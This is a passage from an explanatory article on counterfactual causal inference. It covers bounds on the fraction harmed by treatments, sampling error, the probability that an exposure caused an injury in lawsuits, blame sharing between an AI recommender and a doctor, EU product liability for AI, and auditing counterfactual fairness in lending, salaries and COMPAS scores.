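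Sarvet and Stensrud then prove that, if the trial and the records can properly be combined, the lower bound on counterfactual harm is above zero exactly when the treatment is harmful on average among the people who would choose it or among those who would not. With a trial alone, the lower bound is above zero exactly when the treatment is harmful on average overall. This is because the lower bound, as in the calculation for the drug on sale, is the total of the average losses in the groups that lose. They conclude that counterfactual logic is unnecessary for detecting harm. They answer the point about imaginary numbers by saying that mathematicians have often looked for, and found, proofs that don't use them.

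Sarvet and Stensrud have the stronger argument on Mueller and Pearl's example, since average effects within the two groups show everything the counterfactual bound shows. But their theorem concerns only whether the data prove that some harm occurs, so it does not show that the amount of harm is irrelevant. Neither kind of analysis can distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2 in a trial, so anyone who prefers treatment 1 because it harms nobody still needs the counterfactual quantity and has to work with its upper bound.

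For the drug on sale, the interventionist analysis also suggests the odd policy from the addiction programme of finding out what each patient would choose and doing the opposite. Survival would be 80% among those who wanted the drug and 90% among those who did not, or 85% overall, compared with 80% if everyone took it. The policy would work only until patients learned of the rule and changed their answers.

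### More than two outcomes or treatments

Many outcomes have degrees. Suppose that some of the surviving patients are left with a disability:

| | Dies | Survives with a disability | Recovers fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Treated | 20% | 50% | 30% |

Survival still rises from 50% to 80%, but full recoveries fall from 40% to 30%, so the treatment makes at least 10% of patients worse off. Kallus gives sharp bounds for the share of people whose outcome would be worse with treatment. For any threshold y on the outcome scale,

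P(Y1 < y) − P(Y0 < y) ≤ P(Y1 < Y0) ≤ P(Y1 < y) + P(Y0 > y).

The upper limit holds because a person who scores at least y with treatment and at most y without it cannot be worse off with treatment. The analyst tries every threshold and keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. Here, setting y at full recovery gives the highest lower limit, 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and setting y at death gives the lowest upper limit, 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The range of 0.1 to 0.5 is wider and higher than the 0 to 0.2 found for survival alone because it also counts patients who live but lose a full recovery. Anyone reporting a fraction harmed therefore needs to state which losses it includes.

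The same method works for continuous outcomes such as income or blood pressure, and an analyst can require a minimum loss so that trivial changes do not count. An analyst can also set a separate threshold for each action, as *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (Chaoge, Han and colleagues, 2026) does. The paper studies the probability of necessity, but the joint probability in its formula can also describe harm. For example, if half of untreated patients have blood pressure below 130 and a fifth of treated patients have blood pressure of 150 or above, then the share of patients who would be below 130 untreated and at least 150 treated is between 0 and 0.2.

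With several treatments, a claim about harm may involve more than two potential outcomes. Suppose that 50% of patients would live with no drug, 90% would live on a low dose and 80% would die on a high dose. The share of patients for whom all three are true is at most 0.5, the smallest of the three figures. It is at least 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.8 − 2 = 0.2, because patients for whom at least one is false make up at most 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.8 of the total.

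Observational records also tighten these limits. Each person received only one treatment, so anyone who fits all three descriptions did not receive at least two of the three treatments. Suppose we count, for each treatment, the people who would respond to it as described but received a different one, and then add the three counts. Everyone who fits all three descriptions is counted at least twice, so half the total is another upper bound.

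Until recently, sharp bounds for such claims required the kind of numerical search described earlier, over every combination of response type and treatment. This search has 15,625 unknowns when the treatment and outcome have five values each, and 100 billion when they have ten. Shu and Li proved in October 2026 that simple formulas published earlier that year give the sharp bounds for treatments and outcomes with any finite number of values.

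Characteristics can matter even more when there are several treatments. Shu, Lei and Li (2026), in *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge*, invent a study of 900 people and a drug meant to prevent diabetes. They ask what share of people would stay healthy if they took it regularly, develop prediabetes if they took it occasionally and develop diabetes if they never took it. Each response on its own has a probability above one half, and the upper bound on the combination is 0.551. Dividing people by family history reduces the bound to 0.033, because in each family-history group a different one of the three responses occurs in only one person in 30. They chose these figures to make the point, so we can infer little about real studies from the size of the improvement.

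### Sampling error

All the bounds so far assume exact probabilities, but a real study has to estimate them. The larger of two noisy estimates tends to be too high, and the smaller tends to be too low. Estimated lower bounds are therefore often too high and estimated upper bounds too low, which makes the interval look narrower than it should. The problem is worst when two of the numbers in a formula are nearly equal. Cheng and colleagues show that ordinary confidence intervals are adequate when one number clearly determines the bound. Near a tie, they use a special simulation method instead of the standard bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and fails in this case.

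They also calculate that 1,921 trial participants and as many observational records are enough, in the worst case, to estimate each bound to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. An earlier calculation had required 6,147 of each. In their simulations, the average error fell below 0.05 with fewer than 300 of each, and they suggest that about 500 can work well in practice. But they averaged errors in both directions, which can cancel out. The spread of their results shows that a single study with 481 of each could still be quite inaccurate.

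A margin of 0.05 may also be too coarse, because the lower bound for the drug on sale is itself only 0.05. With 1,921 people in each source, and the trial's participants split equally between its arms, the margin of error for the lower bound would be about 0.04. Allowing for error at both ends, the analyst should report a range of roughly 0.01 to 0.23 instead of 0.05 to 0.2. Estimating the lower bound to within 0.01 would take about 28,700 people in each source.

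### Whether a small trial contains more information

In *Counting Defiers*, Neil Christy and Amanda Kowalski (2024) argue that, for the people who took part in a trial, some values between the bounds are more compatible with the data than others. In their example, a doctor has six patients who smoke and offers three of them, chosen at random, a payment for quitting. Two of those three quit, compared with one of the other three. Payments might harm some patients by undermining their own motivation, so that they would quit without the offer but not with it.

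If the quitting rates in the two arms hold for all six patients, four would quit with the offer and two without it. The number harmed is then 0, 1 or 2. For each of these numbers, one can count how many of the 20 ways to choose three patients out of six would have produced the observed result.

| Would quit either way | Helped | Harmed | Would never quit | Choices that give the observed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
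| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 of 20 (60%) |

In the last row, for example, the offer must go to two of the four "helped" patients (six ways) and one of the two "harmed" patients (two ways). The observed result is therefore most likely if the payment harms two of the six patients and least likely if it harms one.

This is consistent with the claim that a trial cannot identify the fraction harmed in a population. If the six patients are drawn at random from a large population, those who receive the offer show only how often people quit with it, and the others show only how often people quit without it. The probability of the result then depends only on those two rates, so every harmed fraction within the bounds fits the data equally well. The extra information exists only for a fixed group, because placing a patient in one arm removes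 that patient from the other.

The data are also weak evidence of how many people were harmed. Christy and Kowalski reanalysed an experiment in which 82% of people agreed to be organ donors when donation was the default, compared with 43% when they had to opt in. Their most likely estimate is that the default put off 21 of the 115 participants, or 18%, which is the upper Fréchet bound. But the data are only about 1.1 times as probable under that estimate as under the best explanation in which the default put off nobody. Their 95% range runs from 0 to 34 people, and an estimate designed to minimise the average squared error is 9.6%. In a trial that paid 306 of 612 pregnant smokers to quit, their most likely number harmed is 0, with a range from 0 to 71.

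In an earlier paper, *Starting Small*, Christy and Kowalski (2024) go further and say that the Fréchet bounds are not sharp in finite samples because they ignore how the trial assigned treatment. In the smoking example, though, the assignment makes some of the three possible numbers more likely than others without ruling any out. They also consider a trial of high-dose vitamin C in 28 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The treatment looked very promising, but later trials had mixed results. The most likely split is that vitamin C helped 21 of the patients and harmed the other 7, which they suggest as a possible reason for the later results.

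That split would mean that the vitamin determined whether each patient lived or died, with nobody well enough to survive or ill enough to die regardless. Few doctors would believe this of sepsis. The method tends to favour explanations with few response types, because more of the possible assignments then produce the observed result. With evidence this weak, medical knowledge about which response types are plausible should count for more than the likelihood.

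## Bounding the probability that an action caused an event

When a patient dies after taking a drug, a court may have to decide whether the drug was to blame. The two sides may disagree only about whether the patient would have died anyway. The probability that the patient would have survived without the drug, given that they took it and died, is called the probability of necessity. It is written P(Y0=0 | A=1, Y=1), where Y=1 now means that the event occurred. No experiment can identify this probability without further assumptions, so an expert witness can usually offer only a range.

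### Bounds from a trial alone

Suppose again that 50% of patients recover without treatment and 80% recover with it, and that a patient took the drug and recovered. This patient must be "always well" or "helped", and these two types make up 80% of all patients. The bounds on the fraction harmed imply that between 30% and 50% of all patients are "helped". The probability that the drug caused this recovery is therefore between 30/80 and 50/80, or 37.5% to 62.5%.

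Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, give the general formula. If RR is the relative risk, P(Y1=1)/P(Y0=1), then

max{0, 1 − 1/RR} ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min{1, P(Y0=0)/P(Y1=1)}.

These bounds are valid only if the person resembles the trial's participants and the decision to take the drug gives no further information about how that person would respond. Dawid and colleagues illustrate the second condition with Ann, who takes an aspirin for a headache. An onlooker might infer from her decision that the headache is bad and that she is less likely than most people to recover. Ann already knows how bad it is, so she learns nothing new from her decision. She could use a trial of people with similar headaches, but the onlooker could not.

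### Adding records of people's choices

In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl drop the second condition by combining a trial with records of people who chose for themselves. Their bounds, which they prove are sharp, are

max{0, [P(Y=1) − P(Y0=1)] / P(A=1, Y=1)} ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min{1, [P(Y0=0) − P(A=0, Y=0)] / P(A=1, Y=1)}.

The denominator, P(A=1, Y=1), is the share of the population who took the action and had the event, like the person in the dispute.

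In the lower bound, P(Y=1) is how often the event happens when people choose for themselves, and P(Y0=1) is how often it would happen if nobody took the action. Subtracting the second from the first cancels out people who don't take the action, because they contribute equally to both. The difference equals the number of events the action causes among people who choose it, minus the number it prevents among them, so the number it causes must be at least as large as this difference.

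In the upper bound, P(Y0=0) is the share of people who would avoid the event if nobody took the action. Subtracting P(A=0, Y=0), the share who did not take the action and avoided the event, leaves the share who took the action but would have avoided the event without it. The action can have caused the event only in this last group.

The only trial data in either bound come from the untreated arm. Neither bound uses the outcomes of people assigned the drug, because the records already show how the people who chose it fared.

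### The drug-death example

Tian and Pearl apply the bounds to an invented lawsuit over the death of Mr A, who chose to take a drug to relieve his symptoms. In a randomised trial, 1.6% of people died with the drug and 1.4% without it, so the manufacturer argues that the drug raises the death rate only slightly. The excess fraction, the share of deaths with the drug beyond those expected without it, is (1.6 − 1.4)/1.6 = 12.5%.

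The trial and the records of people who chose for themselves together prove that the drug killed Mr A, although the records alone make the drug look even safer. In the records, 0.2% of those who took the drug died, compared with 2.8% of those who did not, and the two groups were the same size. To see why the drug must have killed him, consider 2,000 people, half of whom would choose the drug.

| Deaths | Among the 1,000 who would choose the drug | Among the 1,000 who would not | Total |
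|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses freely | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Nobody takes the drug | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Everyone takes the drug | 2 | 30 | 32 |

The first row comes from the records, and the trial gives the totals in the other two. If nobody took the drug, 1.4% of the 2,000 people would die, which is 28. The 28 people who avoided the drug and died would still die, and they account for the whole total. So nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, but two of them did die. The lower bound is (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1.

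Tian and Pearl explain that the terminally ill patients avoid the drug when they have a choice. The trial gave it to some of them anyway, and most of the deaths in its treated arm would have happened without the drug. The 12.5% applies to a randomly chosen patient who was assigned the drug and died, but not to Mr A, whose choice to take the drug showed that he was not terminally ill.

They describe the figures as contrived, and the conclusion is also sensitive to small changes in the death rate without the drug. If that rate were 1.45% instead of 1.4%, the lower bound would be 0.5, and at 1.5% it would be 0. Estimating the rate to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 53,000 people in the untreated arm. If the rate were below 1.4%, the two sources would be inconsistent, because 1.4% of the population already consists of people who avoid the drug and die.

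Suitable data are also hard to find for a real lawsuit. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) points out that the bounds need two sets of data on people comparable to the individual. In one, researchers assigned the treatment at random, and in the other, people came to take it in the same way as the individual did. When it is uncertain whether the exposure took place, the paper multiplies the probability of necessity by the probability that the person was exposed, given the outcome. If these were 70% and 60%, the probability that the exposure caused the event would be only 42%.

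### The doubling-of-risk rule

In many civil cases, the claimant must show that the defendant's action "more likely than not" caused the injury, which lawyers often interpret as a probability above 50%. If the relative risk (RR) is above 2, then 1 − 1/RR is above 0.5, so the claimant meets this standard provided there is no confounding. In *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about swine flu vaccination and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, a US federal court reasoned that a relative risk above 2 was enough to meet the claimant's burden of proof on causation, according to a passage quoted in Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*.

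A relative risk below 2 means only that the lower bound on the probability of causation is below 50%, so the probability itself may still exceed 50%. In the trial with recovery rates of 50% and 80%, the relative risk is 1.6, but the probability that the drug caused a given recovery could be as high as 62.5%. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, also concludes that when the relative risk is below 2, epidemiological evidence alone does not show whether causation is more likely than not.

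The rule is thus safe for a claimant to rely on, but not for a defendant. To show from the two rates that an exposure probably did not cause an injury, a defendant would need an upper bound below 50%. The bound is that low only if the share of exposed people who are injured is more than twice the share of unexposed people who are not. That is impossible for a rare disease, because almost everyone who is unexposed avoids it. If a chemical raised the rate of a cancer from 10 to 12 cases per 10,000 people, the probability that it caused a particular case could be anything from about 17% to 100%.

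Researchers also disagree about whether such figures apply to an individual. The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark argued that epidemiological evidence may not prove causation in a specific case, because it cannot account for everything particular to the claimant. In the journal version of their paper, Tian and Pearl reply that the probability would always be 0 or 1 if one took account of every relevant detail. They doubt that the legal standard demands this, and think lawmakers who wrote "more probable than not" meant courts to use the most specific features for which reliable data exist. This reading is reasonable because the standard mentions probability, but it makes the answer depend on which features somebody happened to record.

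### Why the excess fraction is too low

Experts often present the excess fraction as the probability of causation. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, calls this one of the most common errors experts make and reports that it has entered judicial precedents and legislation. The two quantities are equal if there is no confounding and the exposure never prevents the event. If the exposure causes some cases and prevents others, the excess fraction reflects only the number caused minus the number prevented.

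Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, identify a second problem, which arises even if the exposure never prevents a case. They imagine a group of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear weapons test, 24 of whom develop leukaemia within 20 years. No cases occur in the first five years, and six occur in the last five. Two explanations fit these facts:

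- The radiation brought every case forward by five years. Without it, the last six cases would have occurred after the 20-year period, and the other 18 would have occurred within it, but later than they did.
- The radiation caused mutations that led to leukaemia in six soldiers and had no effect on the other 18.

Under both explanations, there are six more cases than there would have been without the radiation, so the excess fraction is 25%. But the radiation contributed to all 24 cases under the first explanation and to only six under the second. The etiologic fraction, Greenland and Robins's term for the share of cases to which the exposure contributed, is therefore 100% under the first and 25% under the second. Even a perfect unexposed comparison group would not show which explanation is right, so choosing between them requires biological knowledge.

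The difference matters in law. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts treat an exposure as a cause if the event would otherwise not have happened or would have happened later. A soldier whose leukaemia came five years early would therefore have a claim, although he does not count towards the excess. The probability of necessity also depends on how the event is defined. Defining it as "leukaemia within 20 years" leaves out the 18 soldiers who would have fallen ill within that period anyway, while defining it as "leukaemia by the date on which this soldier fell ill" includes them.

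The excess fraction can never exceed the etiologic fraction, so using it in place of the etiologic fraction understates causation, and more so the longer the study runs. Greenland and Robins give the extreme example of people born in 1860 who caught rabies. Rabies killed all of them, but they would all have been dead 120 years after infection anyway, so by then the excess fraction is zero.

This error disadvantages claimants in a court that requires a relative risk above 2. Greenland and Robins describe an exposure that halves everyone's remaining life. In their model, it exactly doubles the death rate, so a claimant would fail the test even though the exposure hastened every death.

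Other errors can instead make causation look more likely than it is. The fraction calculated from rates of new cases per year, rather than from the share of people ill by a given date, can be above or below the etiologic fraction. Confounding can also inflate a relative risk.

### What narrows the interval

As with the fraction harmed, background information about trial participants can raise the lower bound. In an example from Dawid and colleagues, aspirin doubles the recovery rate from 18% to 36%, so the probability that it caused Ann's recovery is between 50% and 100%. Suppose the trial also recorded a characteristic that half of the participants have. Aspirin raises the recovery rate from 12% to 60% among people with the characteristic and lowers it from 24% to 12% among the others.

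| What is known | Probability that aspirin caused Ann's recovery |
|---|---|
| Overall recovery rates only | 50% to 100% |
| Rates for each group, but not which group Ann is in | 67% to 100% |
| Rates for each group, and Ann has the characteristic | 80% to 100% |
| Rates for each group, and Ann does not have it | 0% to 100% |

Learning which group Ann belongs to can even widen the interval, as the last row shows, and a claimant in her position would do better without being tested.

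Information about how an action works can lower the upper bound. In another example, 12% of people recover without aspirin and 30% with it, so the interval is 60% to 100%. A further assumption is that aspirin works only by changing whether a substance is present in the blood. The substance is present in 25% of people who take aspirin and 2.5% of those who do not. The recovery rate is 90% for people with the substance and 10% for those without it.

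Aspirin can then cause a recovery in only two ways. It may produce the substance in someone who recovers only with it, which happens in at most 0.25 × 0.9 = 22.5% of people. Or it may remove the substance from someone who recovers only without it, which happens in at most 0.025 × 0.1 = 0.25%. The total is 22.75%, and dividing by the 30% who recover on aspirin gives an upper bound of about 76%. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that no hidden factor affects both the substance and recovery.

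If aspirin also has a direct effect that bypasses the substance, a similar formula applies, but it does not always give a tighter upper bound. Dawid and colleagues give an example in which it yields 95% and the simple formula yields 88%, so an analyst should calculate both and use the lower. Measuring such a substance does not change the lower bound in either case, so it is more useful to a defendant than to a claimant.

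Analysts often know only part of the causal diagram, or have separate studies of several characteristics but none that recorded them all. In *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, Xie and Li (2026) handle both situations with a numerical search like the one described earlier. Each known rate and causal assumption becomes an equation that the shares of the different types must satisfy.

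They tested the method on the share of people whom an action helps, using 1,000 simulated populations for each setting. With six characteristics studied separately, the average width of the interval fell from 0.40 to 0.32. The most informative characteristic alone reduced it to 0.325. The same equations bound the probability of necessity, but the simulations did not measure how much the method narrows those bounds. Including information about intermediate steps makes the search for the bounds harder, and the computer may settle on a value that is not the true extreme. The reported interval would then be too narrow, which is worse in a lawsuit than an interval that is too wide.

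Researchers can also ask people what they would choose before assigning them an action at random, which is the form of counterfactual randomisation used in the addiction programme. Raghavan and Bareinboim derive bounds from the outcomes of this experiment. With only two actions, their bounds are the same as Tian and Pearl's, because researchers can already work out from a trial and records how the people who chose the action would have fared without it. The experiment can help when there are three or more actions.

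Suppose equal numbers of people choose no drug, a low dose and a high dose. Of those who choose no drug, 10% die, and of those who choose the high dose, 50% die. An ordinary trial shows that 20% of the whole population would die without the drug. The death rates without the drug in the low-dose and high-dose groups must then add up to 50%, but the trial does not show how to divide this between them. If the high-dose group's rate without the drug is 50%, the drug might have killed none of them. If it is 0%, the drug killed everyone in that group who died. The probability that the high dose caused a given death could therefore be anything from 0 to 100%.

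If the researchers had recorded each participant's preferred dose, they might have found that only 10% of the high-dose group would die without the drug. At least 40 of every 50 deaths in that group would then be due to the drug, so the interval would narrow to between 80% and 100%.

### Several agents acting in sequence

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), by Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, studies methods for dividing blame among several people or AI systems that contribute to an outcome. The methods compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Suppose an AI system recommends treatments, a doctor makes the final decision, and 70% of patients survive. A better AI system alone would raise survival to 80%, a better doctor alone would make no difference, and improving both would raise it to 90%.

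The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could be improved. Improving the AI system adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share of the blame is the average, 15 points. The doctor's share is the average of 0 and 10, or 5 points. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that the Shapley value can fail to reward agents for performing better, while another well-known method, the Banzhaf index, can assign too much blame. Their own method avoids both faults but leaves some of the loss unexplained.

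All of these methods need only the average result of each combination of policies, which a trial or an accurate simulator can supply. They therefore assess how the agents generally behave, and cannot show whether a particular patient would have lived if the AI system had made a different recommendation.

*Agent-Specific Effects*, a 2024 paper by Triantafyllou, Radanovic and others, studies how much of an action's effect passes through other agents' responses. In the hospital, this would be the part of a bad recommendation's effect that arose because the doctor followed it. For a single past case, the calculation changes the action but keeps the background noise fixed, so it requires an assumption about how the noise affects each variable. The paper assumes that each variable's possible values have a fixed order, and that a higher noise value never produces a lower value of the variable. The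 inverse sampler described earlier follows the same rule, and reordering its tokens changed the counterfactual answer. The order may be obvious for blood pressure, but it is much less obvious for a doctor's choice among five drugs.

### A legal presumption of causation

Courts have to reach a verdict even when the interval runs from 12.5% to 100%. One solution is a rule about who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and the European Union's new product liability law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, contains one. The directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

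Article 10(4) applies when, even after the defendant has disclosed evidence, the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving that a product was defective, that the defect caused the damage, or both, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. If the claimant shows that the defect, the causal link, or both are likely, the court must presume them. The directive's recitals give the example of a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system.

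The presumption shifts the burden of missing evidence from the injured person to the manufacturer, who often has better access to the product's workings. It does not make causation more probable, and a court that applies it has not measured the probability of necessity. The directive allows the manufacturer to rebut the presumption. A company that had stored its software's inputs and random seeds could try to do so by rerunning the software without the alleged defect and showing that the output is the same.

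## Auditing counterfactual fairness

An auditor can test how a lender's software responds to race by changing only the race in an applicant's input, or a sign of race such as a name, and seeing whether the decision changes. Anyone who can run the software can do this swap test, as in the audit of traffic-camera footage. Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, instead concerns what the software would have decided if the applicant had lived as a person of another race, which could have changed their whole record, including schooling, jobs and address. Testing the software cannot answer this on its own, because it does not show what that other record would have been.

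### A known rule with an unknown verdict

Suppose a lender approves a loan if and only if the applicant has a steady job (W=1). The auditors have the source code, which simply outputs W. Half of the people in group A have steady jobs, and so do half of those in group B. Two towns fit this description:

- In the first town, finding a steady job is like winning the toss of a fair coin, and a person's group has no effect on it.
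- The second town has an employer on each bank of a river. Half of each group grew up on each bank, and people work near home. The east-bank employer hires only group A, and the west-bank employer hires only group B.

In the second town, someone from group A who grew up on the east bank has a job but would not have one as a member of group B. Someone from group A who grew up on the west bank has no job but would have one as a member of group B. If U is a coin flip that equals 1 for the east bank and 0 for the west, then W equals U for group A and 1 − U for group B. Changing a person's group would therefore reverse their employment status and the lender's decision.

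The records of group, employment and loans look the same in both towns. Even an impossible experiment that assigned people to groups at birth would produce 50% employment in each group. The lender's code ignores the applicant's group, so a swap test changes no decisions in either town. But the lender is counterfactually fair in the first town and violates counterfactual fairness for every applicant in the second. Recording which riverbank each applicant grew up on would distinguish the towns, but an auditor seldom knows which unrecorded fact to look for.

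A system can also fail a swap test and still be counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues describe a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so pricing by colour alone overcharges them. Suppose the insurer instead scores each car for showiness, and members of group B choose cars two points showier than equally aggressive members of group A. The insurer corrects for this by subtracting two points from group B's scores. If an auditor relabels a group B driver as group A and leaves the car unchanged, the premium rises. But if the driver had really belonged to group A, the car would have been two points less showy and the premium would have been the same. Deleting race from the formula would make the insurer pass the swap test but overcharge group B.

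### Why the full causal diagram is not enough

Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the problem in the two towns is general. If the protected attribute affects the decision through at least one feature, observational data do not identify the measures behind counterfactual fairness, either for one individual or for everyone with the same record. This holds even when the auditor knows the complete causal diagram and nothing confounds any of the relationships in it.

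The probability P(D(s′)=d | S=s, X=x) is hard to calculate because it conditions on features that the attribute has influenced. The record x is the one the person has as a member of group s, so it is a value of X(s). The decision D(s′) depends on X(s′), the record the same person would have had in the other group. An auditor would need to know which values of X(s) and X(s′) occur together in one person, but only one of the two records is ever observed. The same cross-world dependence prevents a trial from identifying the fraction harmed.

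The problem disappears if the auditor conditions only on the attribute, or on the attribute and features it does not affect. P(D(s′)=d | S=s) does not involve X(s), and data identify it when there is no confounding. An auditor could therefore estimate how the admission rate of women, or of women aged 30, would change if they were men, but not how it would change for women with a particular exam result.

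Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate the result with a company where women perform one point better than men on average. The executive who sets salaries pays for performance but also adds one point for being a man. Two models fit the company's data and have the same diagram:

- A man who performs one point above the male average would, as a woman, have performed one point above the female average. His advantage in pay exactly cancels the difference in performance, so he would have earned the same.
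- A man who performs one point above the male average would, as a woman, have performed one point below the female average. He would have earned two points less.

Performance is spread symmetrically around each group's average, so no one could tell from payroll data which model is right. Salaries are counterfactually fair in the first model but not in the second. The first model also exposes a weakness in the criterion, because the executive openly favours men and a test of counterfactual fairness would not detect it. The test adds up all the effects of gender, which sum to zero in this model.

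### Three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness mainly as a way to design predictors. They prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. Finding such variables takes assumptions, which they sort into three levels of increasing strength:

- **Level 1.** The designer decides which recorded features the attribute does not affect, and uses only those.
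- **Level 2.** The designer assumes that a hidden trait, unaffected by the attribute, helps to produce the recorded features. The predictor uses an estimate of this trait.
- **Level 3.** The designer specifies the functions exactly, for example by assuming that each feature equals a contribution from the attribute plus an individual error term. The predictor uses the error terms.

They tried this on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades, entrance exam scores, race and sex. Level 1 left no usable predictors, because they believed race and sex had affected every recorded score. For Level 2, they assumed a hidden trait called "knowledge" that influenced all the scores. For Level 3, they subtracted from each score the value expected for the student's race and sex.

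The typical prediction error was 0.873 for an ordinary model with every feature and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. The counterfactually fair predictors had errors of 0.929 at Level 2 and 0.918 at Level 3, which makes stronger assumptions. These errors were only 5–6% higher than the ordinary model's.

The Level 3 assumption has a weakness that these error figures do not measure. The predictor treats a student who scored five points above the average for their race and sex like any other student with a five-point lead. It is fair only if each student would have kept that lead as a member of another race. In the second salary model, such a lead turns into a deficit. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments on every variable cannot, in general, refute structural equations, and call such models provisional conjectures.

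Their check of the two ordinary predictors has the same limit. They assumed the Level 2 model was true, used it to generate students' scores under a different race or sex, and compared the predictions. The predictions changed with race but hardly with sex. This measures unfairness under the assumed model and cannot confirm that the model describes real students.

*Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) shows how even Level 1 can go wrong, using an example about predicting salaries. Race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects which car a person buys. An analyst who mistakenly thinks that the choice of car affects salary, rather than the reverse, will conclude that race does not influence the choice of car, and will use that choice as an input to a predictor meant to be fair. An analyst with few records from a minority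 group might miss the effect of race on education. Ma and colleagues' method does not need a ready-made causal model, but it assumes, among other things, that salary depends on its direct causes in the same way in every group.

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), which builds on the work of Kusner and colleagues, presents causal models as descriptions of how unfairness arises. It defends them as a way to state assumptions explicitly and expose them to criticism. This is a good reason to use causal models in design, where the designer can publish the assumptions and let others object. It helps less when an auditor must declare an existing system fair or unfair and an equally well-supported model would reverse the verdict.

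### What an auditor can identify

The direct effect, such as that of gender on admission to Berkeley with the choice of department held fixed, is much easier to estimate. Let z stand for background features such as age, and m for features that gender may affect, such as the department. If no hidden factor confounds these relationships, the direct effect for women is

Σ [P(D=1 | s₁, z, m) − P(D=1 | s₀, z, m)] × P(z, m | s₀),

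where the sum runs over all combinations of z and m. The bracket compares men and women with the same background who applied to the same department. The last factor weights each comparison by the share of women in that position. The formula never asks which department a woman would have chosen as a man, so the auditor does not need two versions of anyone's record.

The average difference can be zero even when departments have opposite biases. Suppose that 35% of women apply to a department that admits 73% of men and 60% of women, and the other 65% apply to one that admits 13% of men and 20% of women. The admission rate for men is 13 points higher than for women in the first department and 7 points lower in the second, so the weighted average difference is 0.35 × 13 − 0.65 × 7 = 0. Gender affects decisions in both departments, so the auditor should report each department's difference as well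 as the average.

Plečko and Bareinboim connect the direct effect with "disparate treatment" in American law, under which a claimant can argue that a similarly situated person from another group would have fared better. "Disparate impact" covers practices that look neutral but disadvantage a group, though employers can defend some of them as necessary to the business. To apply that defence, an auditor may need to separate acceptable indirect routes from unacceptable ones, which is sometimes impossible.

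A bank's fraud filter might reject any application in which the phone's area code does not match the home postcode. Ethnicity may affect where people live, and where they live determines both codes. To measure only the effect of ethnicity through the area code, an auditor must combine the area code of the neighbourhood where a person would have lived as a member of the other ethnic group with the postcode of the neighbourhood where the person actually lives.

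Suppose the city has two neighbourhoods, and each ethnic group is split evenly between them. If ethnicity has no effect on where anyone lives, the codes in this imagined application match and the effect is 0. If everyone would have lived in the other neighbourhood had their ethnicity been different, the codes never match and the effect is 1. In both cases, all the codes in the bank's actual records match and nobody is rejected.

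Researchers call a variable like the neighbourhood a "recanting witness", because it has to take one value on one route and a different value on another. Wu and colleagues call the corresponding diagram a "kite graph". An auditor can avoid the problem by treating all the routes through the neighbourhood alike, but that may mean counting an acceptable route as discrimination or excusing an unacceptable one.

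### Bounds on unfairness

When a fairness measure is not identified, an auditor can still bound it. In 2019, Yongkai Wu, Lu Zhang and Xintao Wu published bounds on counterfactual fairness for settings without hidden confounding. *PC-Fairness*, by Wu and colleagues, then extended the approach to path-specific effects and hidden confounding, with sharp bounds. Their method is the kind of numerical search described earlier, over every way each variable could respond to its causes.

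Tighter bounds can change whether a decision is judged fair. Wu and colleagues call a decision fair if both bounds on the effect lie between −0.1 and 0.1. For one group in their simulated data, the earlier bounds were −0.438 and −0.021, too wide to establish whether the decision was fair. The new bounds were −0.078 and −0.021, so the decision was fair. They also compared the methods on eight groups in the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records. The new bounds show discrimination in four groups and fairness in one, and leave three undecided, while the earlier bounds left four undecided.

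Hidden confounding makes the results much less useful. In a simulation that included it, the intervals for all four groups were exactly 1 wide, such as −0.455 to 0.545. An auditor who knew only how often the system actually favoured each group would report the same intervals.

Large diagrams are a problem here too, because a yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes can respond to those causes in over four billion ways. Wu and colleagues point out that only the variables that prevent identification need this treatment.

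Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, use random sampling instead of an exact search, and do not require the auditor to know the diagram in advance:

1. A causal-discovery program finds diagrams that fit the patterns of association in the data.
2. The auditor discards those that contradict background knowledge, such as a diagram in which a criminal record changes a person's age.
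3. For each remaining diagram, a sampler draws thousands of causal models that fit the data and calculates the fairness measure in each.
4. The auditor sorts the results and reports the range of the middle 95%.

### The COMPAS risk scores

Rho and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica published a set of COMPAS scores in 2016, after finding that the program overestimated risk more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. The analysis counts any score above 5 out of 10 as high.

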